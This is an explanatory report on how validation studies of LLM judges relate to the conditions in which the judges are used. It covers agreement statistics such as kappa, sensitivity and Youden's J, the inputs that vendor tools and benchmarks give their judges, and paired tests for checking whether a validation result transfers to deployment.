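# How well validation studies of LLM judges match the conditions in which the judges are used

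## What an LLM judge is and how it is validated

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade, label or compare a model's outputs. Developers use judges when a simple program cannot check the answers, as with essays, summaries or medical advice, and paying people to read every output would cost too much. They use the verdicts to score models on benchmarks, hold back releases, raise alarms about live traffic and reward models during training. In this report, "production" means any routine use of this kind, in which somebody acts on the verdicts.

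Before relying on a judge, a careful team runs a validation study. People grade a sample of responses, the judge grades the same sample, and the team counts how often the verdicts match. If they match often enough, the team infers that it can trust the judge to grade responses that no person will read. This inference can fail if conditions in production differ from those in the study.

### The judge as a function

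A judge works as a function: inputs go in and a verdict comes out. Here is a short invented prompt with its fields marked.

```
[instructions]      Decide whether the response is correct. Apply the
                    rubric. Reply with one word: PASS or FAIL.
[question]          At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?
[rubric]            Pass only if the temperature is within 2 °C of the
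                    true value and the response gives a reason.
[reference answer]  About 90 °C, because air pressure falls with altitude.
[response]          About 96 °C, because the air is thinner up there.
```

The response is the output under test. The rubric is the set of written criteria the judge must apply. This one is written for a single question, though many are general. The reference answer is what the prompt presents as correct. The right verdict here is FAIL, and the judge only has to compare 96 with 90 to reach it. Without the reference answer, the same model judging the same response would have a different task, because it would have to know the boiling point or work it out. It might well pass a fluent answer that gives a plausible reason.

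*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in describing an evaluation function whose inputs are the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and an optional reference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) adds the prompt template and the judge's settings, and treats the function as random because the same inputs can produce different verdicts on different runs. A judge's input configuration is everything the judge is given, including its instructions, the order of the fields and the output format. It includes details that look cosmetic, because these can change the verdict. When Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested, though the test covered only ten questions and two small OpenAI models.

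In pointwise grading, as in the prompt above, the judge scores one response alone. In pairwise grading, it sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either mode can include a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes drawbacks of both modes. Pairwise grading scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. A pointwise judge may miss a small difference between two good answers, and its scores may shift if the judge model changes.

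In pairwise grading, unlike pointwise grading, the order of the answers can also affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues swapped pairs of very similar answers and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases. Newer judges are more consistent, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one of them, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap. A common remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

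Pairwise and pointwise judging can disagree about the same material. Yagubyan had two judges compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and also score every answer separately 50 times. The average scores within a pair differed by 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one side significantly higher overall. Yet the judges kept naming winners when they compared the answers directly. The pairs were close by design, so the two modes would probably disagree less on ordinary material. Even so, a pairwise validation study is indirect evidence about a judge that will be used pointwise.

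### MT-Bench and agreement with human preference

The usual way of validating a judge goes back to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chat models and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader on 85% of first-turn votes, while two human graders agreed with each other on 81%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. The figures without ties became the basis of the standard argument for using LLM judges, which is that a strong model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

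Even this first study did not give the judge the same inputs for every question. GPT-4 graded mathematics badly, including problems that it could solve when asked directly, because the answers on display misled it. On ten mathematics questions, each graded in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. Generating GPT-4's own solution in a separate call, and then pasting it into the prompt as a reference, cut them to 3. MT-Bench accordingly supplied references for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and the human graders could consult a reference solution for such questions too. (The references were not always right: *No Free Labels* (2025) documents an error.)

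The human votes also differed in format from the benchmark's scores. People chose between pairs of answers, whereas the published MT-Bench score is pointwise: GPT-4 grades each of a model's 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. To compare the two, Zheng and colleagues converted pointwise scores into implied preferences, which matched 85% of human votes when ties were excluded and 60% when they were included. This is decent evidence that people tend to prefer the higher-scored answer, but it is hardly evidence of what an average of 8 means. Within weeks, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post from LMSYS, the group behind the benchmark, added the GPT-4 scores to a public leaderboard and cited the paper as their validation.

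Judges then spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on natural language generation and found that under 1% of those published before 2023 used judges, compared with 46% of those published in 2025. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, only 254 (37.4%) compared it with human verdicts. Researchers who validated judges mainly measured their agreement or correlation with people. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that the field adopted this criterion without asking what the human verdicts themselves measure. Researchers can instead test judges on pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. *JudgeBench* (2024) did this with hard questions, and a GPT-4o judge that first wrote its own reference answer scored 56.57%, where guessing would give about 50%.

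### What the agreement figures measure

Suppose a validation study covers 100 responses. Human graders pass 80 of them and fail 20, and the study treats these labels as correct. The judge passes 78 of the 80 good responses and 12 of the 20 bad ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Humans fail | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement is the share of responses on which the two verdicts match, here 78 + 8 = 86 out of 100, or 86%. A program that printed PASS every time would reach 80%, only 6 points lower.

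Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement Pe that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their overall pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here the humans pass 80% and the judge passes 90%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the conventional Landis–Koch scale, also used in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 0.46 is "moderate" agreement.

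Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct responses that the judge passes, 78/80 = 0.975. Specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it fails, 8/20 = 0.40. (Studies that look for faults, such as safety violations, often count the fault as the positive class, which swaps the two names.) Youden's J is their sum minus one, which here gives 0.975 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.375. A judge whose verdicts carry no information has a J of zero, whether it passes everything or decides at random. Despite its 86% agreement, this judge passes 12 of the 20 incorrect responses, and teams usually use a judge to catch such responses.

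Real judges can be worse than the invented one. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on checking feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have scored about 92%. A newer model showed a milder bias toward approval on a different task. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of required elements. It accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of those present.

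Agreement and kappa both depend on the mix of good and bad responses in the sample, even when the judge is unchanged. If the invented judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and half the responses in a batch are good, agreement falls to 69% and kappa to 0.375. In a batch that is 99% good, agreement rises to 97% while kappa drops to 0.19. J is 0.375 throughout. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main validation results, citing Cicchetti and Feinstein's 1990 account of high agreement with low kappa.

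The same arithmetic helps in interpreting published figures. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable model behaviour, reports 86.7% agreement between its judge and human raters, with a kappa of 0.71. The agreement is close to that in the example, but together the two figures imply chance agreement of roughly 54%, so the labels must have split much more evenly than 80 to 20. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies, whose samples may have differed considerably in their mix of labels.

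Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that teams should choose judges by J or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges identically. One of their cases has 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of them violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the clean responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has a higher J (0.61 against 0.49). Their argument is about judges used to compare how often different models misbehave. A team that has to investigate every alarm by hand might reasonably still prefer the second judge, which is a reason to publish sensitivity and specificity as well as any single summary.

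Correlation, another common statistic, is a looser test of agreement, because a judge that always scores a little lower than people do can correlate with them almost perfectly while rarely giving the same score. Han and colleagues tested 54 judges, of which 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also passed their kappa-based test of whether a judge agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

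### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity, though in everyday use a "reliable judge" can mean both. A judge is reliable if it returns the same verdict when given the same inputs again. It is valid if its verdict measures what its users claim it measures, such as correctness. Random error reduces reliability, and systematic error reduces validity.

Reliability is the easier of the two to test because it needs no human labels. In Yagubyan's repeated comparisons, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and a majority vote needed 11 repetitions to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Repetition averages out noise but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

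*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found that two LLM judges scored consistently but agreed poorly with human graders. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each scored 300 responses three times on a scale of 0 to 100. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of responses respectively, but their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human graders. Disagreement among the graders cannot explain this, since their scores correlated with each other at 0.967. Both judges are small, old models, and the responses came from a very weak model, so the gap between consistency and agreement with humans may not be the same size in current judges. Any judge can have such a gap, though, because it can give the same wrong score each time.

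Some reliability statistics do not describe the judge. One is the KR-20 coefficient, which reflects how consistently the items on a checklist rank the responses. Zhu computed a KR-20 of 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on error-free labels. A perfect grader would therefore have scored about the same as the judge, though a team might read 0.52 as a sign that its judge is poor. A team needs trusted labels to learn how often a judge is right and in which direction it errs.

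Judges are usually validated against human labels, which have limits of their own: *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that surface features alone can reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. Even with sound labels, a large sample and high specificity, a validation study measures only one judge with one input configuration on one set of responses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts to 0.24 on concepts that researchers had perturbed. Besides checking different material, a judge in production may have no reference answer, use a different rubric or score responses from a newer model. The problem is to tell when a validation result will hold despite these differences.

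## What judges are given in production

Public evidence about what judges receive comes from vendors' guides to evaluation tools, which include sample prompts for customers to copy, and from researchers' descriptions of graders they have run. The inputs vary widely, in large part because some uses let a team prepare material for the judge in advance and others do not.

### Four uses of a judge

For a validation study, the most important difference between benchmark scoring, release tests, live monitoring and training is whether a reference answer can exist, which requires someone to know the question early enough to answer it. Judges have other uses too. For example, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also covers judges that pick the best of several responses.

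Benchmark authors choose their questions in advance and reuse them for every model, which makes it practical to write references or rubrics. Even so, each item in PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks, took about three hours of expert time, including its rubric, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade written legal answers.

A release test also runs on a stored set of questions, and a team could write a reference for each one, but many teams don't. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams about their AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Fifteen of the teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

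Other teams have test questions but no correct answers to them. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's government technology agency piloted its testing workflow on chatbots for finance claims, human resources and procurement. The software can generate test questions to suit different kinds of user. A preset check compares the chatbot's responses with source documents, so nobody has to write the correct answers.

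A new question from a user normally has no reference answer. If the team already had a correct answer, it could often send that to the user and skip the model. Other evidence may be available, such as a price list or a page of company policy, or may arrive later. In one case Pan and colleagues studied, an agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, and its developers learn of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. Such outcomes could serve as labels in a later validation study, but they come too late for the judge to use.

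Some judges look for evidence themselves. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that carry out checks before giving a verdict, whereas an ordinary judge works only from its prompt. The inputs of a judge that carries out checks depend on what it looks up, so a validation study has no fixed set of inputs to copy.

In training, the questions usually come from a dataset, so the judge can be given references and rubrics, but the model produces new responses at every step. Training also requires a very large number of verdicts. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using scores from automatically generated rubrics as the reward. Each update used up to 64 questions with eight responses to each, and the rubrics averaged about 23 criteria. At one call per criterion, that is up to roughly 12,000 calls for each of the 152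 updates, so a long judge prompt would add a lot of computation.

### Vendors' sample prompts

OpenAI's *Graders* describes a service in which a developer writes a judge prompt with placeholders, which the software fills from a row of the dataset and the output of the model under test. The sample prompt has placeholders for the reference answer and the model's answer, but it does not include the question. The judge is instructed to give 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer somewhat similar in meaning and 0 otherwise.

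Leaving out the question can matter even when the reference is correct. Suppose the question asks for any prime number between 10 and 20, the reference is 13 and the model answers 17. A judge given only the two numbers should give 0 under these instructions, but one that also had the question could see that 17 is right too. The service accepts any field in the dataset, and adding the question takes only one more placeholder, so the sample shows only what OpenAI chose as an illustration.

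The same kind of grader can score an evaluation or supply the reward in reinforcement fine-tuning, where a model learns from the scores its answers receive. OpenAI recommends checking a grader on answers that experts have already ranked, and its example gives the grader a reference answer along with each answer to be scored. A good result would support using the grader when it has a reference answer. OpenAI is now retiring graders and the workflows they belong to, though teams may well use their old prompts in other tools.

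Microsoft offers graders of the same design in its Azure service. Each row of its sample dataset holds a query, a response and a correct answer, which it calls the ground truth. The sample score grader gives its model the response and the ground truth but not the query. Its instructions are to rate "response quality" from 0 to 1, with no explanation of how to use the ground truth. The sample label grader uses the same dataset but shares no input with the score grader. It gives its model only the query and classifies the query's sentiment, so it does not judge a response.

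Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* documents a tool that many developers use for release tests. In its basic design, the judge compares the output with a rubric. A longer template that developers can copy from the guide adds the original question. Other checks give the judge a reference answer, the documents a search system retrieved, or several outputs to choose between, and one lets it search the web. A reader who knows only that a team uses Promptfoo therefore knows very little about what its judge receives.

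The guide also explains how to calibrate a judge by labeling 30 to 50 examples, refining the rubric until the judge agrees with more than 90% of the labels, and then testing it on held-out examples. In the sample calibration files, the text standing in for the model's output contains both the question and the answer. In the guide's opening example of a test, however, the judge receives the answer and a rubric but not the question. A team that copied both examples would include the question when validating its judge but omit it from its release tests.

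### Graders in published work

In research on question answering, the judge usually receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats this as the standard protocol. The answer-accuracy metric in RAGAS, an open-source evaluation library, is a variant of it. According to Han and colleagues, the metric uses two prompts that present the same three texts in different orders, and the judge returns a score of 0, 2 or 4 for each. The software divides both scores by four and averages them, so scores of 2 and 4 give a final score of 0.75.

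LLM judges of legal work are often given more information. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of German law problems whose judge receives the task, an expert's solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order. For a full case, the judge scores ten general dimensions in one call, including the correctness of the result, the quality of the legal reasoning and the use of terminology. Short questions have a separate rubric with only four dimensions.

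In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges and three human examiners graded essays from a mock Thai bar examination. Both groups received the question, the model answer, the candidate's essay and the official grading regulation, which defines eight tiers of answer. Each LLM judge had to choose a tier and then a score within that tier's range.

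HealthBench, a medical benchmark, uses rubrics instead of reference answers. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations, and a language model generated most of the conversations. The HealthBench grader receives the conversation and a rubric item, and judges whether the response meets that item.

Tkachenko and colleagues leave out the conversation and give their judge, which they call a verifier, only the response and one criterion. They took this arrangement from an earlier benchmark, ProfBench. It relies on each criterion making sense by itself, as many do. For example, a judge can check whether a response tells the user to call emergency services without knowing that the user's friend has eaten peanuts.

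The rubric for the boiling-water question in the previous section would fail this requirement, because a judge that does not know the altitude cannot apply "within 2 °C of the true value". The rubric would have to say "gives a temperature between 88 and 92 °C", which puts the reference answer in the rubric. A judge can therefore have the correct answer even when its prompt has no field for a reference. Tkachenko and colleagues also applied their verifier to HealthBench questions with the physicians' own rubrics, so two teams can report scores on the same questions and rubrics from judges that received different inputs.

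Agent benchmarks often use a judge for only part of the grading. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with people, uses ordinary code to check the final state of the environment and whether the agent respected protected actions. A judge with a fixed rubric grades natural-language outcomes and the quality of the interaction. This division seems sensible, but it leaves the judge with the cases where correctness is hardest to establish.

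DeepResearch Bench tests long research reports. The judge scores each report on many criteria, and the benchmark supplies a reference report. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examines ten such cases, with 254 criteria in total. The reference is an example of good work rather than a correct answer, since another report could make different points and be just as good.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges at Meta that monitor customer-service agents in production. The agents work for many businesses. The judges have no single correct reply to compare with, and the same statement about delivery times can be true for one business and false for another. They therefore receive the whole conversation together with the business's catalogue, frequently asked questions and written procedures. The conversation has to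 be complete because some faults, such as asking twice for the same order number, are not visible in any single turn.

Each of Meta's judges gives a yes-or-no verdict on one dimension, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the business's procedure. A separate program combines the verdicts into an overall result for the conversation and determines whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from information the business never supplied. All the judges get their facts from one store with version numbers, so two judges cannot grade the same conversation against different price lists.

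Other systems have the judge score every criterion in one call. The default judge in Petri, a tool for auditing models' behaviour, scores all the dimensions of its rubric this way, though *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) adds a version that scores one dimension per call with the same wording. Grading criteria together saves money, but both Tan and colleagues and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that it tends to make the verdicts worse.

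The table sets out the main configurations. For vendors' tools, it describes the sample or basic design, which customers can change.

| System | Question | Response | Reference | Rubric | Other material | Criteria per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, score sample | No | Yes | Yes | Three-level scale | None | One |
| Microsoft, score sample | No | Yes | Yes | 0–1 quality scale | None | One |
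| Promptfoo, basic design | No | Yes | No | Yes | None | One or several |
| Promptfoo, longer template | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None | One or several |
| RAGAS answer accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three-level scale | None | One, in two prompts |
| BenGER, full cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | General | None | Ten |
| Thai bar examination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Official regulation | None | One overall grade |
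| HealthBench | Conversation | Yes | No | Written for the conversation | None | One |
| Rubricon verifier | No | Yes | No | Written for the question | None | One |
| Meta's business agents | Conversation | Yes | No | General | Business facts and procedures | One |

### How common each configuration is

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) comes closest to a count of judge configurations, though it covers software as vendors ship it. It examines 27 default templates and documented examples from eight vendors, including OpenAI and Promptfoo. Thirteen of the 27 supply a reference answer, and all of them use a single call and ask for a holistic score. The paper also describes the question as present in every call, which is hard to reconcile with Promptfoo's basic design, so the count of templates with reference answers is probably more reliable.

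Even an exact count of templates would not show how often people use each one. Customers can rewrite or ignore a default, and one popular template might produce more verdicts than all the others together. Many teams may write their own prompts, though the evidence is weak. In interviews by Pan and colleagues, 17 of the 20 teams had built their agents without an outside framework, and they may have built their judges the same way.

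Nagl's survey lists 19 evaluations of automatic graders for written legal answers. Twelve use a rubric written for the particular task, six a reference answer, five general criteria and two a pairwise comparison, with some evaluations counted more than once. Most of the 19 are research benchmarks, whose developers could prepare material for every question. A law firm checking answers to its clients' new questions would have much less to give a judge.

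Surveys of practitioners record which evaluation methods teams use, but not what information the judges are given. Of the 31 respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluated deployed agents, 52% used an LLM judge and 74% used human review, with 39% using both. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people check responses. These teams described a process in which the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the responses with low scores and a random sample of the rest. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study, likewise found that practitioners wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on human judgement.

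*State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, found that 37.3% of respondents ran evaluations on live traffic. Among those with agents in production, the figure was 44.8%. Live questions rarely come with reference answers, so judging without a reference is probably fairly common. The survey does not establish this, because some live evaluations do not use a judge.

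Documentation describes the possible configurations and published prompts show what some teams do, but how often teams use each configuration is unknown. Calling a validation set-up "typical" is therefore a guess, as is calling it unrealistic without naming the use in question.

### Choosing a condition to copy

Judges receive different inputs in different production uses, so a team has to choose which use its validation study will cover and then reproduce the inputs of that use. A study that gives the judge a question and a reference matches the use of the RAGAS metric quite closely but matches live monitoring poorly. A study that leaves out the reference would differ from BenGER's normal operation, and it would still lack the business documents that Meta's judges receive.

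A team that uses what it considers one judge in several ways may need several validation studies. Suppose the team writes reference answers for 200 test questions, finds that the judge grades responses to those questions accurately, and then uses the judge on live traffic. Live traffic has no reference answers, so someone has to remove the reference field from the prompt or fill it with something else. Either change gives the judge a different task from the one the team validated it on.

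*Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of question answering over legal documents, changed what its judge was given partway through. In early runs, the judge compared two answers without a reference. In later runs, it decided which answer better matched a verified reference. The paper also includes an audit of verdicts against verified answers. An audit of the later judge would be weak evidence of the earlier one's accuracy, even if both used the same underlying model.

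Luo and Gao partly avoid the problem by running the same judges on stored test conversations and on live ones. When the results differ, they can look for the cause in the conversations, since the judges have not changed. They can use the same judges because these rely on the business's own documents, which are available in both settings. A judge that needs a reference answer for each question is harder to use in both.

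Software updates can also change a configuration, as happened with DeepEval, one of the packages that *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* covers. Between versions 4.1.5 and 4.2.0, its developers corrected a judge prompt that misdescribed the direction of its own scores. They also deleted "otherwise I WILL DIE" from two other prompts. A team that upgraded after its validation study would have put a slightly different judge into production, perhaps without noticing.

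## From a validation result to a claim about deployment

A deployment claim says that a judge's verdicts will be accurate enough for a particular use in production, mostly on responses that nobody will label. To get there from a validation result, a team has to accept five premises:

1. The judge agreed with the labels in the study.
2. In production it receives the same input configuration, or a different one that leaves its error rates unchanged.
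3. The production responses are like those in the study, or the error rates do not depend on the differences.
4. The labels measure what matters in production.
5. The remaining error is tolerable for the intended use.

If all five hold, the team can rely on the verdicts in that use. An agreement figure, however high, supports only the first.

### Validity belongs to a use

The practice of presenting validation as an argument comes from educational testing. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) is its best-known statement. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) summarises Kane as saying that people who use a standardised test make at least three inferences. They infer a score from what the candidate wrote, then the candidate's likely performance on similar tasks, then what the candidate can do outside the test. If an early assumption lacks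 evidence, the whole argument fails.

The validity of a test depends on its use. An English test might be good enough for placing students in language classes but useless for hiring translators. Likewise, a claim that an LLM judge has been validated is incomplete unless it names the use.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this kind of measurement theory to computer systems. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that its framework treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context, and divides it into seven parts. Agreement with human graders is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that a measurement correlates with other measurements of the same thing. Deployment also depends on predictive validity (whether the scores predict the outcomes they should) and consequential validity (what happens when people act on the scores). Chehbouni and colleagues object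 that early judge studies relied mainly on convergent validity.

Cizek disputes the use-based view in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, arguing that what a score means and whether to use it are separate questions that need different methods. Cizek has a point about the methods, because counting correct verdicts cannot settle how many errors a hospital should accept. But a team that intends to act on the verdicts has to answer both questions.

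### What each premise requires

Evidence of agreement should include sensitivity and specificity, each with its uncertainty, measured on responses that the team did not use to refine the prompt. The hypothetical judge in the first section correctly failed 8 of 20 bad responses, and with so few cases the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 22% to 61%.

The judge and the human graders must also have done the same task, which is not always the case. In SummEval, a collection of human-graded summaries that many judge studies use, the graders saw five summaries together and rated them from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues found studies in which the judge instead rated one summary at a time or compared two, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One prompt contrasted fluency with "disfluency", a term for a problem with speech.

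A team can check the premise about inputs by logging the complete text of some production calls and comparing it with the text of the study's calls. For any difference, the team needs either to run a paired test, described below, or to have a good reason to think the difference is harmless.

Testing the premise about responses requires labels from production. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* suggests a "silent mode" trial, in which the judge grades real clinical cases but nobody sees or acts on its verdicts. If experts label a sample of those cases, the trial tests the judge on real inputs and real responses together. The review also recommends repeating the validation periodically, since standards of care change and a judge may keep applying old ones.

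Human graders' labels, like the judge's verdicts, may not measure the right thing. To test the labels, a team could check whether responses that graders passed led to fewer complaints or reversed decisions than those they failed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* proposes testing the judge on edited responses. The judge's verdict should change when a small edit alters the quality being judged, and stay the same when an edit leaves that quality unchanged.

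How much error is tolerable depends on the decision, and a validation statistic can look respectable while measuring a different ability from the one the decision requires. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores, but using them to pick the best of four answers to each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Most of the variation was between prompts, because some prompts drew better answers than others from every model. The judge's scores reflected these differences, which raised the overall correlation but does not help choose between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. Landesberg accepts that the overall figure may still suit a benchmark that only compares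 models across many prompts.

### The matching condition

The premises about inputs and responses are there to secure one condition, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, state exactly. The probability of each verdict, given the true label, must be the same in both settings:

P(verdict | true label) in production = P(verdict | true label) in the study

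For a judge that answers PASS or FAIL, this means the same sensitivity and specificity in the study and in production, though the share of correct responses can change. Suppose the invented judge's error rates stay the same, but half the production responses are bad instead of a fifth. The condition holds, and a team can still use the two error rates to correct an overall score. But a single PASS is much weaker evidence that a response is good, because 38% of the responses the judge passes in production are bad, compared with 13% in the study.

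Lee and colleagues justify the condition by noting that teams commonly use the same judge and prompt in both settings. That helps, but error rates can still differ if the responses do. Suppose a judge passes 20% of short wrong answers and 60% of long ones. If half the wrong answers in the study are long, its specificity is 0.60. If 90% of a new model's wrong answers are long, specificity falls to 0.44, even with the same judge and prompt. Lee and colleagues mention length and style as factors that can have this effect, and discuss a weaker assumption that requires error rates to match only among responses that share these factors.

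Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found such a failure with the questions held fixed. They used a small labelled sample of one system's answers to convert cheap judge scores into estimates of quality, then applied the conversion to other systems answering the same prompts. It worked for a near-copy, a "premium" model and a version with a different prompt. For a system that they had made deliberately unhelpful, the estimates were too high by 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1. (The labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment tests transfer between two automatic graders rather than agreement with people.)

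The inputs in the validation study and in production do not always have to be identical either, because a field that does not affect the verdicts can differ without affecting the error rates. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) removed the detailed scoring criteria from a set of exam questions but kept the official answer, and found no measurable change in the grading.

### The paired test

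To find out whether a field affects a judge's verdicts, a team can run a paired test, in which the judge grades the same responses twice and only that field changes. The questions and answers are identical in both runs, so they cannot cause a difference in the verdicts.

Suppose a team has 100 good and 100 bad responses with trusted labels. With reference answers, its judge passes 95 of the good responses and fails 90 of the bad ones. Without them, it passes 97 of the good responses and fails only 70 of the bad ones. Among the bad responses, 24 verdicts change from FAIL to PASS and 4 from PASS to FAIL, a split that would rarely occur by chance. Removing the references lowers specificity by 20 points and barely changes sensitivity, so it mostly makes the judge more lenient.

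Because judges are noisy, some verdicts would have changed even if the prompt had not. The team should also run the original prompt twice and count the changes. Repeating the prompt measures only this noise, so, as Zhu points out, a team has to vary the wording of its instructions to find out whether the wording matters.

Lin's study shows why pairing is worth the effort. On questions with no published rubric, the judges gave all the answers nearly the same mark, although they disagreed with each other about as much as on questions with more detailed rubrics. The similar marks could be due to the missing rubrics or to the type of question, since most of these questions asked for free-form writing. Lin therefore took twelve questions that did have rubrics and had six judges regrade the same answers, first without the criteria and then without the criteria or the official answer. Only removing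 both had a clear effect. On questions where the marks had originally differed appreciably, the typical spread between answers fell to 68% of its original value.

Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the effect on the marks. The design does not quite establish this, since no run kept the criteria and removed only the answer. The criteria might be useful only when the answer is absent. A team removing two fields should ideally test all four combinations. Lin also had no human labels for the answers, so the experiment shows how the marks changed but not whether they became more or less accurate.

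When several conditions change at once, a drop in performance cannot be attributed to any one of them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) fitted probes, small classifiers that use a judge model's internal signals, on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. Performance fell in all six transfers. The two settings also differed in the model's numerical precision and the permitted length of its replies, so the paper rightly does not attribute the drop to a particular cause.

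### Three hard cases

A validation study can overstate or understate how accurate the judge is in production, and people often assume they know which it does.

A team may validate a judge with reference answers and then use it on live questions that have none. The study will usually overstate the judge's accuracy in deployment, because the judge has lost information it needed. When Lin removed the official answers, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, which suggests leniency. But if the references were wrong, or too narrow for questions with several good answers, the judge may have failed good responses in the study that it would pass in production. Its sensitivity would then be better than reported, even if its specificity were worse. The team cannot know the net effect without checking the quality of the references. A paired test on the old questions, with and without the references, would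 measure the effect of removing them, but live questions may also be harder or more unusual, so the team also needs some live labels.

In the opposite mismatch, researchers test a judge without a rubric, find that it passes many bad answers, and conclude that production judges with rubrics are unreliable. Like a claim that judges are reliable, this conclusion requires the premise that the judge receives similar inputs in the study and in production. If the production rubrics list the facts that a good answer must contain, the study is probably too pessimistic, perhaps severely so. If they only ask for a rating of "response quality", as Microsoft's sample does, the criticism may apply almost unchanged. And if a rubric rewards the wrong things, or the judge applies it too literally, the production judge could be worse than the one in the study. A critic who has not seen the production rubrics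 therefore cannot claim to know whether the study understates or overstates the production judge's reliability. The result is still good evidence about judges that have no rubric.

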